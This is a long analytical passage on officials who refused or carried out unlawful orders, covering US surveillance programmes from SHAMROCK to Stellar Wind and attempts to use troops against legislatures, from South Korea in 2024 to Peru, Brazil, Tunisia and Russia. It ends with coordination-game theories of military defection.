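After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect some communications inside the United States without a court order, under a programme code-named Stellar Wind. For the programme's first year and a half, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who worked on its legality. The Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) gives the fullest public account of what happened when others took over.

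Yoo had argued that the 1978 surveillance law did not cover wartime operations. His successors, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, noticed that he had left out a section of the law that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. Congress would hardly have set that limit if the law did not apply in wartime. They also found that Yoo's memos did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing. In March 2004 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in intensive care, so his deputy, James Comey, was in charge. Comey refused to certify the programme's renewal.

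On the evening of March 10, two senior White House officials, Alberto Gonzales and Andrew Card, took the renewal to the hospital for Ashcroft to sign. Comey got there first. Ashcroft told Gonzales and Card that he shared the legal concerns and that Comey was now the attorney general. Bush signed the renewal the next morning with a certification from Gonzales, his own counsel.

He could do this because no law required the attorney general's signature. Gonzales later explained that the White House had wanted it partly to reassure the NSA and the private companies that were cooperating. The lawyers had leverage mainly because they were ready to resign, and Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters. At about 1:30 in the morning on March 12, the FBI director, Robert Mueller, wrote by hand that he was withdrawing the FBI from the programme until the attorney general clarified its legality,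 and that he would have to resign if Bush ordered the bureau to continue without that clarification. Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush alone later that morning. According to Comey, Bush seemed not to have known the full extent of the objections, though his staff had heard them for weeks. On March 17 Bush agreed to change or stop the activities that the lawyers considered illegal.

Much of Stellar Wind survived. One activity that stopped was the bulk collection of internet metadata, records of who contacts whom and when. Bush withdrew the authority for it on March 19, and the NSA had a week to comply, according to a summary by the EFF, a digital rights group, of a leaked report by the NSA's inspector general. But the Justice Department and the NSA immediately began recreating that authority, according to a passage of the same report quoted in emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes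 No Mention of One Illegal* (2013). By July they had an order from the secret surveillance court that let collection resume.

Meanwhile, the NSA continued to intercept some international calls and messages without a warrant. The lawyers now argued that Congress had permitted this by authorising force against al-Qaeda. The New York Times revealed the interception in December 2005, and by early 2007 the interception too was under court orders. The Inspectors General found that a law Congress passed in 2008 allowed even broader interception of international communications than Bush's orders had under the part of the programme he had acknowledged.

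Comey and his colleagues objected to surveillance without a legal basis, and they largely won on that point. But their revolt did little to shrink the programme, because only one kind of collection stopped, and for less than four months. This may be as much as anyone should expect from the lawyers, who had no mandate to decide how much surveillance the country should have.

Objections to harsh interrogation had a similar outcome. In December 2002 Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, learned from naval investigators that interrogators were abusing prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had approved a list of coercive techniques. Mora complained twice to the Pentagon's top lawyer, William Haynes, without result. On January 15, 2003, he sent Haynes an unsigned memo describing the techniques as at least cruel and possibly torture, and said he would sign it that afternoon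 unless Rumsfeld withdrew them. Rumsfeld suspended them the same day.

The Pentagon then set up a group to review the question, and senior military lawyers from all the services wrote memos of dissent. Haynes's office relied instead on a new opinion from Yoo. In April 2003 Rumsfeld approved a shorter list of techniques based on a final report that Mora never saw. Mora believed the Pentagon had abandoned the report, and learned otherwise only after photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq came out in 2004. His threat to create a signed record had worked because Rumsfeld's office had to deal with him, but he could not object to documents the office no longer showed him. He also had no influence over the CIA's separate interrogation programme.

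A threat to resign worked more cleanly in January 2021, when it stopped President Trump from replacing the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, with Jeffrey Clark. Trump had lost the November election, and Clark wanted to send Georgia's leaders a letter claiming that the Justice Department had serious concerns about the result there. The department had found no fraud that could have changed it. On January 3, Rosen's deputy and the head of the Office of Legal Counsel told Trump in the Oval Office that they would resign if he appointed Clark, and that the department's other leaders would follow. One of them said that Clark would be left running a graveyard. Philbin, who had been close to the centre of the 2004 dispute and was by then a deputy White House counsel, was also ready to resign.

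Trump kept Rosen, and the department never sent the letter. The plan needed the department's credibility, which Clark could not have supplied after a mass resignation. However, the effort to overturn the election continued by other means, and a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol three days later.

### The Unit 8200 letter

These American officials were all senior enough to reach the president or a cabinet secretary. In September 2014, a much more junior group refused to take part in operations against Palestinians in the occupied territories. They were 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, and they announced their refusal in an open letter to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the heads of the army. They said the unit gathered intimate information about people who had nothing to do with violence, and that Israel used it for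 political persecution and to pressure people into becoming informers.

The army rejected the accusations, and politicians from both government and opposition condemned the letter. About 200 other members of the unit signed a reply. In January 2015 the army dismissed the letter's signatories from the reserves. There is no public sign that the unit changed what it collected. The unit had thousands of members, so its work did not depend on the few who signed the letter, and no court or parliamentary committee took up their case. Most of the people under surveillance also had no vote in Israel, so Israeli politicians had less reason to listen than American politicians had in the 1970s.

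### Programmes that nobody stopped

The longest-running abuses in the American record met little internal resistance. The FBI's COINTELPRO programme lasted from 1956 to 1971, and the Church Committee counted more than 2,000 approved actions. Agents forged letters, spread rumours to break up marriages and groups, and in 1964 sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he understood as an invitation to kill himself. Headquarters approved these operations, so a fair number of agents and supervisors must have handled the paperwork.

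Project SHAMROCK lasted twice as long. During the Second World War, military censors had access to all international telegrams. In August 1945, as the war ended, Army officers visited the three main telegraph companies in New York to ask for continued access to foreign governments' messages. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* uses memos from the time to reconstruct what happened next. The companies' lawyers advised them that the plan would be illegal in peacetime. At ITT, one of the three companies, the first official the officers approached flatly refused. After persuading Western Union to cooperate, the officers returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that the company would not want to be the only one to refuse. ITT's president agreed to cooperate if the attorney general declared the plan legal.

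The executives were still nervous and asked for new assurances in 1947 and 1949. The defense secretary told them that their help was essential to the national interest, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In 1948 the administration tried to get Congress to legalise the arrangement, but gave up when committee members disagreed over the bill. As far as the investigating committee could tell, the companies never asked for assurances again after 1949. Only a few people at each company knew about the arrangement, and they assumed that somebody had settled its legality long ago.

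SHAMROCK expanded almost by accident. RCA did not want its employees to pick out the foreign messages, so it gave the government everything to sort. In the 1960s RCA and ITT began to store messages on magnetic tape, which the NSA could copy and sort by computer to pull out telegrams by the names of individual Americans. By the early 1970s its analysts were reading about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies never asked what happened to their American customers' messages, and the NSA never told them. SHAMROCK ended in May 1975, when the Church Committee was already at work.

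The names came from watch lists, which the NSA formalised in 1969 as Project MINARET. In October 1967 the Army had asked the agency for evidence that foreign governments were influencing American peace and Black Power groups. A senior NSA official called the request "unprecedented", yet the agency's director agreed to it the next day. Over six years about 1,200 Americans appeared on the civil disturbance list, and the FBI submitted roughly 950 of the names. Between 1969 and 1973 the watch lists, including a separate one for drug trafficking, produced some 2,000 reports. The committee found no evidence in the reports of significant foreign support for the protesters.

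NSA staff knew that monitoring Americans was not normal work. They left the agency's name off the reports, gave them no serial numbers and kept them out of the regular files. The agency's deputy director later testified that intercepting messages between Americans was outside its mission. At least two attorneys general and two defense secretaries knew in general terms about the monitoring, and none of them stopped it. The Church Committee found that elsewhere, too, senior officials who suspected abuses often kept silent or approved them.

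Pressure from outside the NSA ended MINARET in 1973. The Supreme Court had ruled the year before that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups for security reasons, and a criminal case threatened to expose the watch lists in court. The NSA's new director, Lew Allen, suspended the reports and asked the other agencies to justify their lists. On October 1, Attorney General Richardson told him to stop sending such material to the FBI and the Secret Service. Richardson resigned 19 days later rather than fire Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. No statute expressly prohibited the watch lists, so the next president could have ordered the NSA to start them again.

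### Going round a refusal

Leaders can bypass officials who resist. When IRS commissioners would not supply tax information on Nixon's opponents, his aides often got it from an assistant commissioner, Vernon Acree, according to Time. John Dean, the White House counsel, told Nixon in September 1972 that they had lost this source only because the man had moved to another job.

In 1971 the White House created its own investigative unit. Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence analyst, had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Nixon thought Hoover was not pursuing him hard enough. The unit's job was to stop leaks, so its members called themselves the Plumbers. Egil Krogh, one of the two men in charge, had attended a meeting that led to the Huston Plan. That September the Plumbers organised a burglary of the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Hoover's objection a year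 earlier had supposedly ruled out operations much like this one.

The burglars found nothing useful. Two of the organisers, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, went on to plan the Watergate break-in, where police caught their team. When the earlier burglary came to light, a judge dismissed the charges against Ellsberg. Nixon had bypassed the FBI, an experienced and secretive organisation, but the small group he used instead made mistakes and could be traced to his own staff.

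The Iran-Contra affair followed the same pattern on a larger scale. In 1984 Congress barred the intelligence agencies from supporting the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. President Ronald Reagan's National Security Council staff took over the work, reasoning that the ban did not apply to it. Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff, raised money from Saudi Arabia and private donors and sent the Contras weapons through companies run by a retired general, Richard Secord. He also funded the effort with profits from secret arms sales to Iran. Shultz, who had told Walters to ignore the enemies list, was now secretary of state and opposed those sales, as did the defense secretary. The White House went ahead with the sales and told Shultz little about them.

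The operation collapsed in late 1986, after Nicaraguan troops shot down one of its supply planes and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales. By then it had kept the Contras supplied for about two years against the wishes of Congress. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of North and his superior, John Poindexter, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other officials. Even a clumsy bypass may last long enough to achieve much of its purpose. These bypasses were vulnerable because they needed pilots, donors, middlemen or burglars, any of whom could be caught or talk.

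### Disclosure as a slower check

Officials who cannot stop a programme can tell the public about it. Christopher Pyle, a former captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, revealed in the *Washington Monthly* in January 1970 that the Army had nearly 1,000 plainclothes investigators watching civilian politics. Senator Sam Ervin's Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights took up the matter and hired Pyle as a consultant. The Army cut back the programme and promised to destroy its files. Some of the people the Army had watched sued, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1972, by five votes to four, because they could not show a specific enough injury.

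Within six months, Pyle's article about one programme had also made officials more cautious in another, the Huston Plan, which he knew nothing about. The plan loosened nearly every restriction on domestic surveillance except those on military agents. The Church Committee attributes this exception to the military's reluctance to get involved again with congressional hearings approaching.

Activists exposed COINTELPRO in March 1971 by breaking into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sending its files to newspapers. Hoover shut the programme down the following month. The files showed only part of it. The Church Committee later found that the FBI had used such methods informally for decades before the programme officially began (HeinOnline, 2026). The committee's work led to permanent intelligence committees in both houses of Congress and to the 1978 surveillance law, which Yoo later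 argued the president could bypass.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of its documents in 2013. They revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, a practice that began under Stellar Wind and had continued under secret court orders since 2006. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised it, and a month later Congress passed a law to end bulk collection. The leak also revealed the inspector general's account of how quickly officials had replaced the authority lost in 2004. The government charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since.

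Public disclosure helped check programmes that internal objections had not stopped, but it was slow. The bulk phone programme ran for about 14 years before Congress ended it, and SHAMROCK ran for 30 years before the public heard of it. Most of the people whose messages the NSA read in the 1950s never found out. Snowden also exposed foreign intelligence operations that had little to do with Americans' privacy, and his critics argue that this did serious damage.

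### Why these cases give no success rate

These cases can't show what percentage of unlawful orders officials stop. People who refuse successfully have good reason to tell the story, and a confrontation with a president tends to produce notes, draft letters and hearings, while people who comply rarely say so. The public had never heard of SHAMROCK or MINARET before the Church Committee's inquiry, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office. In the CIA's *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, one of the two investigators assigned to the NSA recalls that the press had published exposés of the CIA and the FBI but not of the NSA, so the investigators had none to start from.

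Even then, the committee nearly missed some of the evidence. The NSA had already destroyed its watch-list reports from before the autumn of 1969. In March 1976, as the committee was about to send its report to the printer, the Defense Department told it that the NSA had "discovered" a SHAMROCK file, which a junior employee had been keeping. Without that file, much less would be known about the pressure on ITT. Other programmes may have ended without leaving such a file.

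Some successful resistance is invisible too. In 1967 Hoover told the NSA that he would resume certain collection methods for it only if the president or the attorney general ordered him to. The NSA's deputy director, Louis Tordella, decided not to ask, because he could not request the attorney general's approval for something illegal. Mitchell had likewise turned down individual parts of the Huston Plan before Huston put them together. Both facts emerged only because investigators were looking into the plan. Officials may often have dropped requests at this stage with hardly anyone knowing.

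Cases of both refusal and compliance are therefore missing from the record, in unknown numbers. A simple count would also treat Hoover's objection, which took four days, as equal to 30 years of handing over telegrams. Most of the known refusals came from senior people whose own name or signature the order required, while the long-running programmes relied on people handling routine requests from another office. That fits the idea that personal responsibility makes officials more willing to refuse. But senior people's refusals are also more likely to end up in archives, and a telegraph clerk who declined to hand over a tape in 1958 would probably have left no record.

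## When leaders ordered soldiers against their own constitution

A leader who sends troops against a parliament cannot hide it for long, so such attempts leave a fuller record than secret surveillance does. The best documented is President Yoon's attempt to use troops against South Korea's parliament on the night of December 3, 2024. Courts have since spent almost two years questioning the people who received his orders.

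### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but the president must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand that. Yoon's party held a minority of the 300 seats, and his opponents needed 151 votes to end martial law. The opposition had cut his budget and proposed 22 impeachments of his officials, and Yoon later described martial law as a warning to the opposition.

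Yoon began a televised address at 10:23 p.m. and declared martial law a few minutes later. Shortly before, he had called 11 cabinet members to his office. Several of them testified that he told them his decision without inviting discussion, Kim Tong-hyung (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. By 10:40 the main opposition party was calling for an emergency session, according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, urged all lawmakers to go to the Assembly, and the head of Yoon's own party called for the declaration to be revoked.

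Helicopters carrying special forces needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace. The officer who could give it, Colonel Kim Moon-sang, refused at 10:46 because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. He refused three times in all, delaying the helicopters by about 40 minutes, according to *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025).

At 11 p.m. a decree took effect that banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. The army chief of staff, Park An-su, issued it after Yoon made him martial law commander. Park asked the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, to close the Assembly, and Yoon called Cho six times. At Seoul's police headquarters, officers argued about whether to comply. A deputy chief who had passed the bar exam told them that a proclamation has legal effect in an emergency, according to testimony in Asia Business Daily's *On Martial Law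 Day, Police Blocked National Assembly*. The Seoul chief, Kim Bong-sik, then gave the order over the radio himself. Police turned everyone away, including lawmakers. Some lawmakers climbed over the wall, and others never got in.

Soldiers smashed a window and entered the main building at 12:24 a.m., according to a timeline in The Korea Times (2024). Aides and Assembly staff piled furniture in the hallways to slow them down. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had told the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, to keep the number of lawmakers in the chamber to 150 at most, one short of a majority. Yoon then called Kwak on a secure phone, said they did not seem to have a quorum yet, and told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Yoon also called the head of the Capital Defense Command, Lee Jin-woo, whose men were to carry the lawmakers out one by one.

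Both generals passed the order down. A brigade commander told a parliamentary inquiry that Kwak's order reached him between 12:50 and 1:00, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. At about 1:02, the 190 lawmakers who had made it inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and soldiers began to leave. Yoon did not announce until 4:27 that he would comply.

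The vote depended on others to enforce it. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out that a South Korean president ignored a similar resolution in 1952. In 2024, the troops withdrew more than three hours before Yoon conceded, so he no longer had soldiers in the building by the time he had to decide whether to comply.

### Who refused and who obeyed

None of the generals in charge of the main units refused outright. Kwak said two days later that removing lawmakers would have been clearly illegal and that he had not done it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Special Forces Commander*. Nobody removed any lawmakers, but Kwak had passed on the order to do so. Police chief Cho was just as inconsistent. He testified that he had decided by 11:36 p.m. not to arrest lawmakers because it was "not right", yet his officers were keeping them out of the building.

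People with less power or a narrower job refused more clearly. Yoon called Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the National Intelligence Service, and asked him to help the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the military's internal security agency. Hong did not comply when its commander, Yeo In-hyung, then asked him to locate 14 people whom troops might need to arrest, including the speaker of the Assembly and the party leaders.

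Yeo's own lawyers also resisted him. He wanted the National Election Commission's servers because Yoon claimed to suspect election fraud, but the command's legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six of her colleagues objected that a search without specific criminal allegations would break the law. Troops still entered the commission, took the phones of staff on duty and filmed its computers, but left without the servers. In the Army's 1st Corps, the legal director, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, advised that the declaration was unconstitutional and that an order based on it was therefore illegal. Won reports that the corps sent no troops, although other corps did. The police lawyer in Seoul had given the opposite advice about the same decree, and the police acted on it.

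The most famous refusal, by Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, is now in dispute. Cho led troops from the Capital Defense Command and received Lee's order to pull lawmakers out. He told units still on their way not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly stands. Won calls him one of the "hidden heroes", and the first special prosecutor regarded his conduct as passive or as a refusal and did not charge him. A second special prosecutor charged him in August 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports the allegations that Cho called out a special task force before the declaration, told subordinates to take batons to the Assembly, and did not immediately withdraw his troops when the illegal order came. His lawyers answer that he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and halted his men to avoid a clash.

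Both accounts of Cho may be largely right, because officers rarely learn the purpose of an operation all at once. A colonel can obey an order at 10:30 because it looks like a drill, and already have troops in the street by 12:30, when he hears the word "lawmakers" and stalls.

### How much the stalling mattered

Kim Moon-sang's refusals are the easiest to assess because the times are known. Soldiers were in the building for 38 minutes before the vote. Had they arrived 40 minutes sooner, they would have broken in at about 11:44, while lawmakers were still climbing the walls, and would have had more than an hour to clear or lock the chamber. However, the soldiers never used much force in their 38 minutes inside, and arriving earlier would have made little difference if they had behaved the same way.

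On April 4, 2025, the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. According to the English text in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the court said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because of soldiers' and police officers' "passive performance of duties". The court added that this did not reduce Yoon's responsibility. It also said he had forced soldiers whose mission was to defend the country to confront its citizens.

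Poor planning is another explanation. The judge who convicted Yoon of insurrection noted that the plan did not seem thorough and that troops had used limited force, according to the news agency Bernama. Some of the restraint came from generals who otherwise obeyed. Lee told his men to go unarmed, and Park forbade the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds. Choi Gi-cheol (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24 that the court that tried them gave both some credit for this, but concluded that Lee's troops avoided violence because field commanders and soldiers were passive and citizens resisted.

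Yoon apparently tried to choose his generals carefully. Prosecutors allege that between March and September 2024 Yeo's command screened generals on the assumption that the commanders who later led the operation would keep their posts, and held back officers who opposed martial law. They also accuse Yeo of ordering background checks on about 25 military judges. Yeo denies that the screening was preparation for martial law and says an earlier defence minister ordered it, which that minister denies. As Financial News' *'DCC Blacklist' Yeo In-hyung* (2026) reports, Yeo points out that a general who had opposed martial law was still a candidate for the top military post. If the allegation is true, the vetting succeeded with the generals but did not extend to the colonels, pilots and lawyers they depended on.

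### The verdicts so far

A Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeals court will rule on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). He already has a final seven-year sentence for bypassing his cabinet, falsifying the martial law document and using his guards to resist arrest.

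On December 4, 2026, an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in a third case, over drones sent into North Korea before he declared martial law. The court found that he approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). Most of the soldiers involved probably saw the flights as an ordinary military mission against an enemy, and there is no report that any refused.

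The people who carried out his orders have also received long sentences. Defence minister Kim Yong-hyun got 30 years, police chief Cho 12 and the Seoul police chief 10, according to JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison*. In September 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yeo to 18 years, Lee to 15, Park to 10, Kwak to nine, and Moon Sang-ho, whose intelligence troops went to the election commission, to 12 (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*). In August, other judges of the same court had given 12 years to the colonel who led the special forces' 707 unit and 10 to the brigadier general who testified about Kwak's call (Yun Jun-ho, Segye Ilbo, 2026). Kwak's sentence is shorter than that of the man he gave the order to. He had told investigators the truth early on, and the special law on these cases requires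 leniency for that.

Courts have not convicted everyone linked to the plot. In October a judge acquitted two former generals accused of helping to plan martial law at a fast-food restaurant (The Korea Herald, *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint*, 2026). In November the Supreme Court ordered a retrial for former prime minister Han Duck-soo, who was serving 15 years. It ruled that he took part in the insurrection when he pressed ministers to sign the decree after the declaration, but not when he earlier suggested a cabinet meeting (Xinhua, *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial*, 2026). That distinction gives some protection to an official who stays and asks the leader to follow procedure.

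Prosecutors have also charged the defence ministry's legal director with dereliction of duty for failing to give the minister legal advice during martial law. In Feaver's framework, these cases make obeying riskier for the next Korean officer who receives such an order. Officers may also conclude that obeying partway and then stalling won't protect them. If so, their safest course is to refuse at the first call, when they know least.

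### Guatemala, Peru and Brazil

On May 25, 1993, President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala suspended much of the constitution and dissolved Congress, the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court. The army went along at first. The Constitutional Court's judges met anyway and declared his decree void. The electoral tribunal refused to organise the vote Serrano wanted. The United States cut aid and threatened Guatemala's trade privileges, and business leaders joined unions and Indigenous groups in opposing him. After a week the court asked the security ministries to enforce its ruling, and on June 1 the army told Serrano he had to leave.

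The court had no troops and Congress could not meet, so the army's change of mind decided the outcome. But the court's ruling gave officers a lawful way to change sides without taking power themselves. When Serrano's vice-president tried to succeed him, the court ruled against him too, and Congress then elected the human rights ombudsman, who had escaped arrest on the first day.

Pedro Castillo's attempt to rule Peru by decree lasted about two hours. On December 7, 2022, facing an impeachment vote that afternoon, the president announced on television that he was dissolving Congress. Ministers resigned, and the armed forces and police said jointly that they would not support a breach of the constitutional order. Congress met early and removed him by 101 votes to 6, and his own police escort detained him on the way to the Mexican embassy. In November 2025, a court sentenced him to more than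 11 years for conspiracy to commit rebellion.

Castillo seems to have given the speech without first securing anyone's support, so his failure is weak evidence of how the army would have responded to a better-prepared president. Although the security forces refused to support him, soldiers and police killed dozens of people during the protests that followed under his successor, Dina Boluarte.

In Brazil, two military commanders refused before the president issued any public order. Jair Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The Supreme Court found that in December Bolsonaro presented the heads of the armed forces with a draft decree for emergency measures that would have overturned the result. The army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, refused to support it. Baptista testified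 that the navy commander, Almir Garnier, put his forces at Bolsonaro's disposal, which Garnier denied.

Baptista, one of the two men who refused, recalled the other, Freire Gomes, telling Bolsonaro that he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Freire Gomes described a milder warning about the legal consequences. Bolsonaro's running mate, the retired general Walter Braga Netto, urged an ally in messages to make life miserable for Baptista and his family. Bolsonaro never signed the decree. On January 8, 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, many of them hoping the army would step in.

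In September 2025 a five-judge panel of the court convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. Garnier got 24 years. The dissenting judge, Luiz Fux, argued that the court lacked jurisdiction and that the acts amounted at most to preparation, which is not a crime. According to the majority, the plan stopped mainly because of the commanders' refusal. Bolsonaro had appointed all three service commanders, replacing the heads of all the services in 2021 and choosing Freire Gomes the following year.

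### When the army took the president's side

Alberto Fujimori did in 1992 what Castillo tried 30 years later. On the night of April 5, he dissolved Peru's Congress and suspended the courts while tanks moved through Lima. The military command declared its support, and troops kept legislators out of the Congress building. Some legislators met elsewhere and swore in a vice-president as the lawful president, but hardly anyone took notice.

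Fujimori had prepared the army before his 1992 coup. A decree of November 1991 let the president choose the service commanders and keep them past the normal retirement date, and he soon put a loyal general, Nicolás Hermoza, in charge of the army. Polls also found that about 80% of people approved of the coup. Peru had come through hyperinflation and was fighting the Shining Path guerrillas, and many voters despised Congress. Foreign governments made him hold an election for a new congress, which his side won. When a group of officers planned to arrest him in November 1992, he had them jailed. He stayed in power until 2000.

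Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, had less need to prepare. On July 25, 2021, after protests over the economy and the pandemic, he dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. He relied on an emergency article of the constitution, though that article required parliament to remain in session. That night, soldiers at parliament's gates turned away the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, while crowds celebrated in the streets. In one poll soon afterwards, 87% of respondents supported Saied's measures. The constitution gave a constitutional court the power to review such measures, but politicians had never managed to set the court up.

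Tunisia's army had won respect in 2011 for not saving the dictator Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, so an army's good record doesn't guarantee that it will refuse an unconstitutional order. Saied's order may not have looked like a crime to the soldiers at the gate, because he was an elected president citing an article of the constitution, and no judge had the authority to tell them that he had misread it. In March 2022 more than half the members of parliament met online and voted to cancel his measures. Saied dissolved parliament the same day.

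### Moscow in 1991 and Washington in 2020

Ministers carried out the Soviet coup of August 1991 against their own president, so it was not a self-coup. The defence minister, the head of the KGB and others confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and declared a state of emergency. At the Russian parliament building in Moscow, Boris Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier, called for resistance, and tens of thousands of people gathered around the building.

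The plotters' plan depended on Alpha, the KGB's elite anti-terrorist unit, to storm the building on the night of August 20. Alpha's officers inspected the site, concluded that an assault would be a bloodbath, and did not attack. Participants disagree about whether the officers refused openly or waited for a final order that nobody wanted to give. The officers had reason to be wary because Alpha had helped seize the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania, that January in an operation that killed 14 people, and Gorbachev had then denied ordering it. The coup collapsed on August 21.

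Two years later Yeltsin attempted a self-coup against the same parliament. When he dissolved it in September 1993, the Constitutional Court ruled against him and the deputies voted to remove him. The army hesitated, and the defence minister, Pavel Grachev, asked for a written order. Yeltsin signed one, and on October 4 tanks shelled the parliament building.

The American case is milder. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, President Trump wanted to use active-duty troops against the unrest. Defense Secretary Mark Esper and General Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued against it in the Oval Office. Esper later wrote that Trump asked whether troops could shoot protesters in the legs. On June 3 Esper said publicly that he opposed invoking the Insurrection Act, the law that lets a president use the military at home. Active-duty troops waited at bases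 near Washington but never went onto its streets. But several governors sent their National Guard troops to the capital, which gave Trump part of what he wanted. He dismissed Esper that November.

Esper and Milley gave advice, which was part of their jobs, and Trump never ordered what he wanted. The Insurrection Act might well have made such an order lawful, so nobody knows how the generals would have responded to one.

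### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out the American episode, in which no order was given and Congress was not a target.

| Case | Could the legislature meet? | Court ruling at the time | Commanders | Public presence | Leader's popularity | Loyalists appointed beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea 2024 | Yes, within three hours | None; removal four months later | Generals obeyed, some subordinates stalled | Crowds at the Assembly | Low, about 20% | Alleged | Failed |
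| Guatemala 1993 | No | Yes, against the president | Obeyed, then turned on him | Broad civic opposition | Low | Little sign of it | Failed after a week |
| Peru 2022 | Yes, at once | None; court's president condemned it | United against | Little in the first hours | Low, about 30% | Attempted in 2021, ended in scandal | Failed in two hours |
| Brazil 2022 | Not tested | None on the plan; convictions in 2025 | Two against, one reportedly for | Supporters camped at barracks | About half the voters | Yes, all three chiefs | Never launched |
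| Peru 1992 | Only in private | None; courts suspended | United in support | Little protest | High, about 80% | Yes | Succeeded |
| Tunisia 2021 | No; online eight months later | No constitutional court existed | United in support | Celebrations | High | Little sign of it | Succeeded |
| Soviet Union 1991 (coup by ministers) | Russian parliament, yes | None that mattered | Split | Tens of thousands at parliament | Plotters had little support | Plotters ran the forces themselves | Failed |

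A leader's attempt to use soldiers against the constitution can fail even when the legislature cannot meet, as happened in Guatemala. In Russia in 1993, a court ruling and a sitting parliament were not enough to stop such an attempt. Appointing the commanders does not guarantee their obedience either, as Bolsonaro's case shows.

Seven cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, because the conditions occurred together. In both successes the leader was popular and the commanders were united behind him, and Yeltsin had also won a national vote of confidence five months before he sent in the tanks. Soldiers may obey a president because he is popular, or a popular president may face fewer protests, so his soldiers never get an order they would hate to carry out. Polls taken after a takeover may also partly measure people's readiness to side with the winner. Researchers have turned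 to statistical studies of defection to separate these explanations.

The table also overrepresents failures, since most of its attempts failed but most of the self-coup attempts that Chin and Wright counted succeeded. Failures attract more attention because they end in trials, which produce testimony. Nobody has questioned the Tunisian soldiers under oath, for example, about whether any of them hesitated at the gate.

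## The conditions under which refusal works

An officer who receives an unlawful order has to guess what the other officers will do. The officer may go to prison for refusing if the others all obey, or for obeying if they all refuse. Much of the research on refusal concerns how people make this guess.

### Officers watch one another

The best-known theory comes from Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Earlier writers had treated coups as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as elections among officers, which the more popular side wins. But most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said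 their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took, according to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). Officers want to be on the winning side, but they also fear starting a civil war, as Singh explains in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022).

The chance of being punished for refusing depends on whether the leader survives, which depends on how many others refuse. This complicates Feaver's model. Suppose an officer rates losing their career as a harm of 100 and obeying the order as a harm of 30. The officer will refuse only if the chance of punishment is below 30%. If no one else refuses, the chance may be 90%, so the officer obeys. If most colleagues refuse too, the leader will probably fall and the chance may be 10%, so the officer refuses. An army can therefore settle into general obedience or general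 refusal, and either is stable once everyone expects it.

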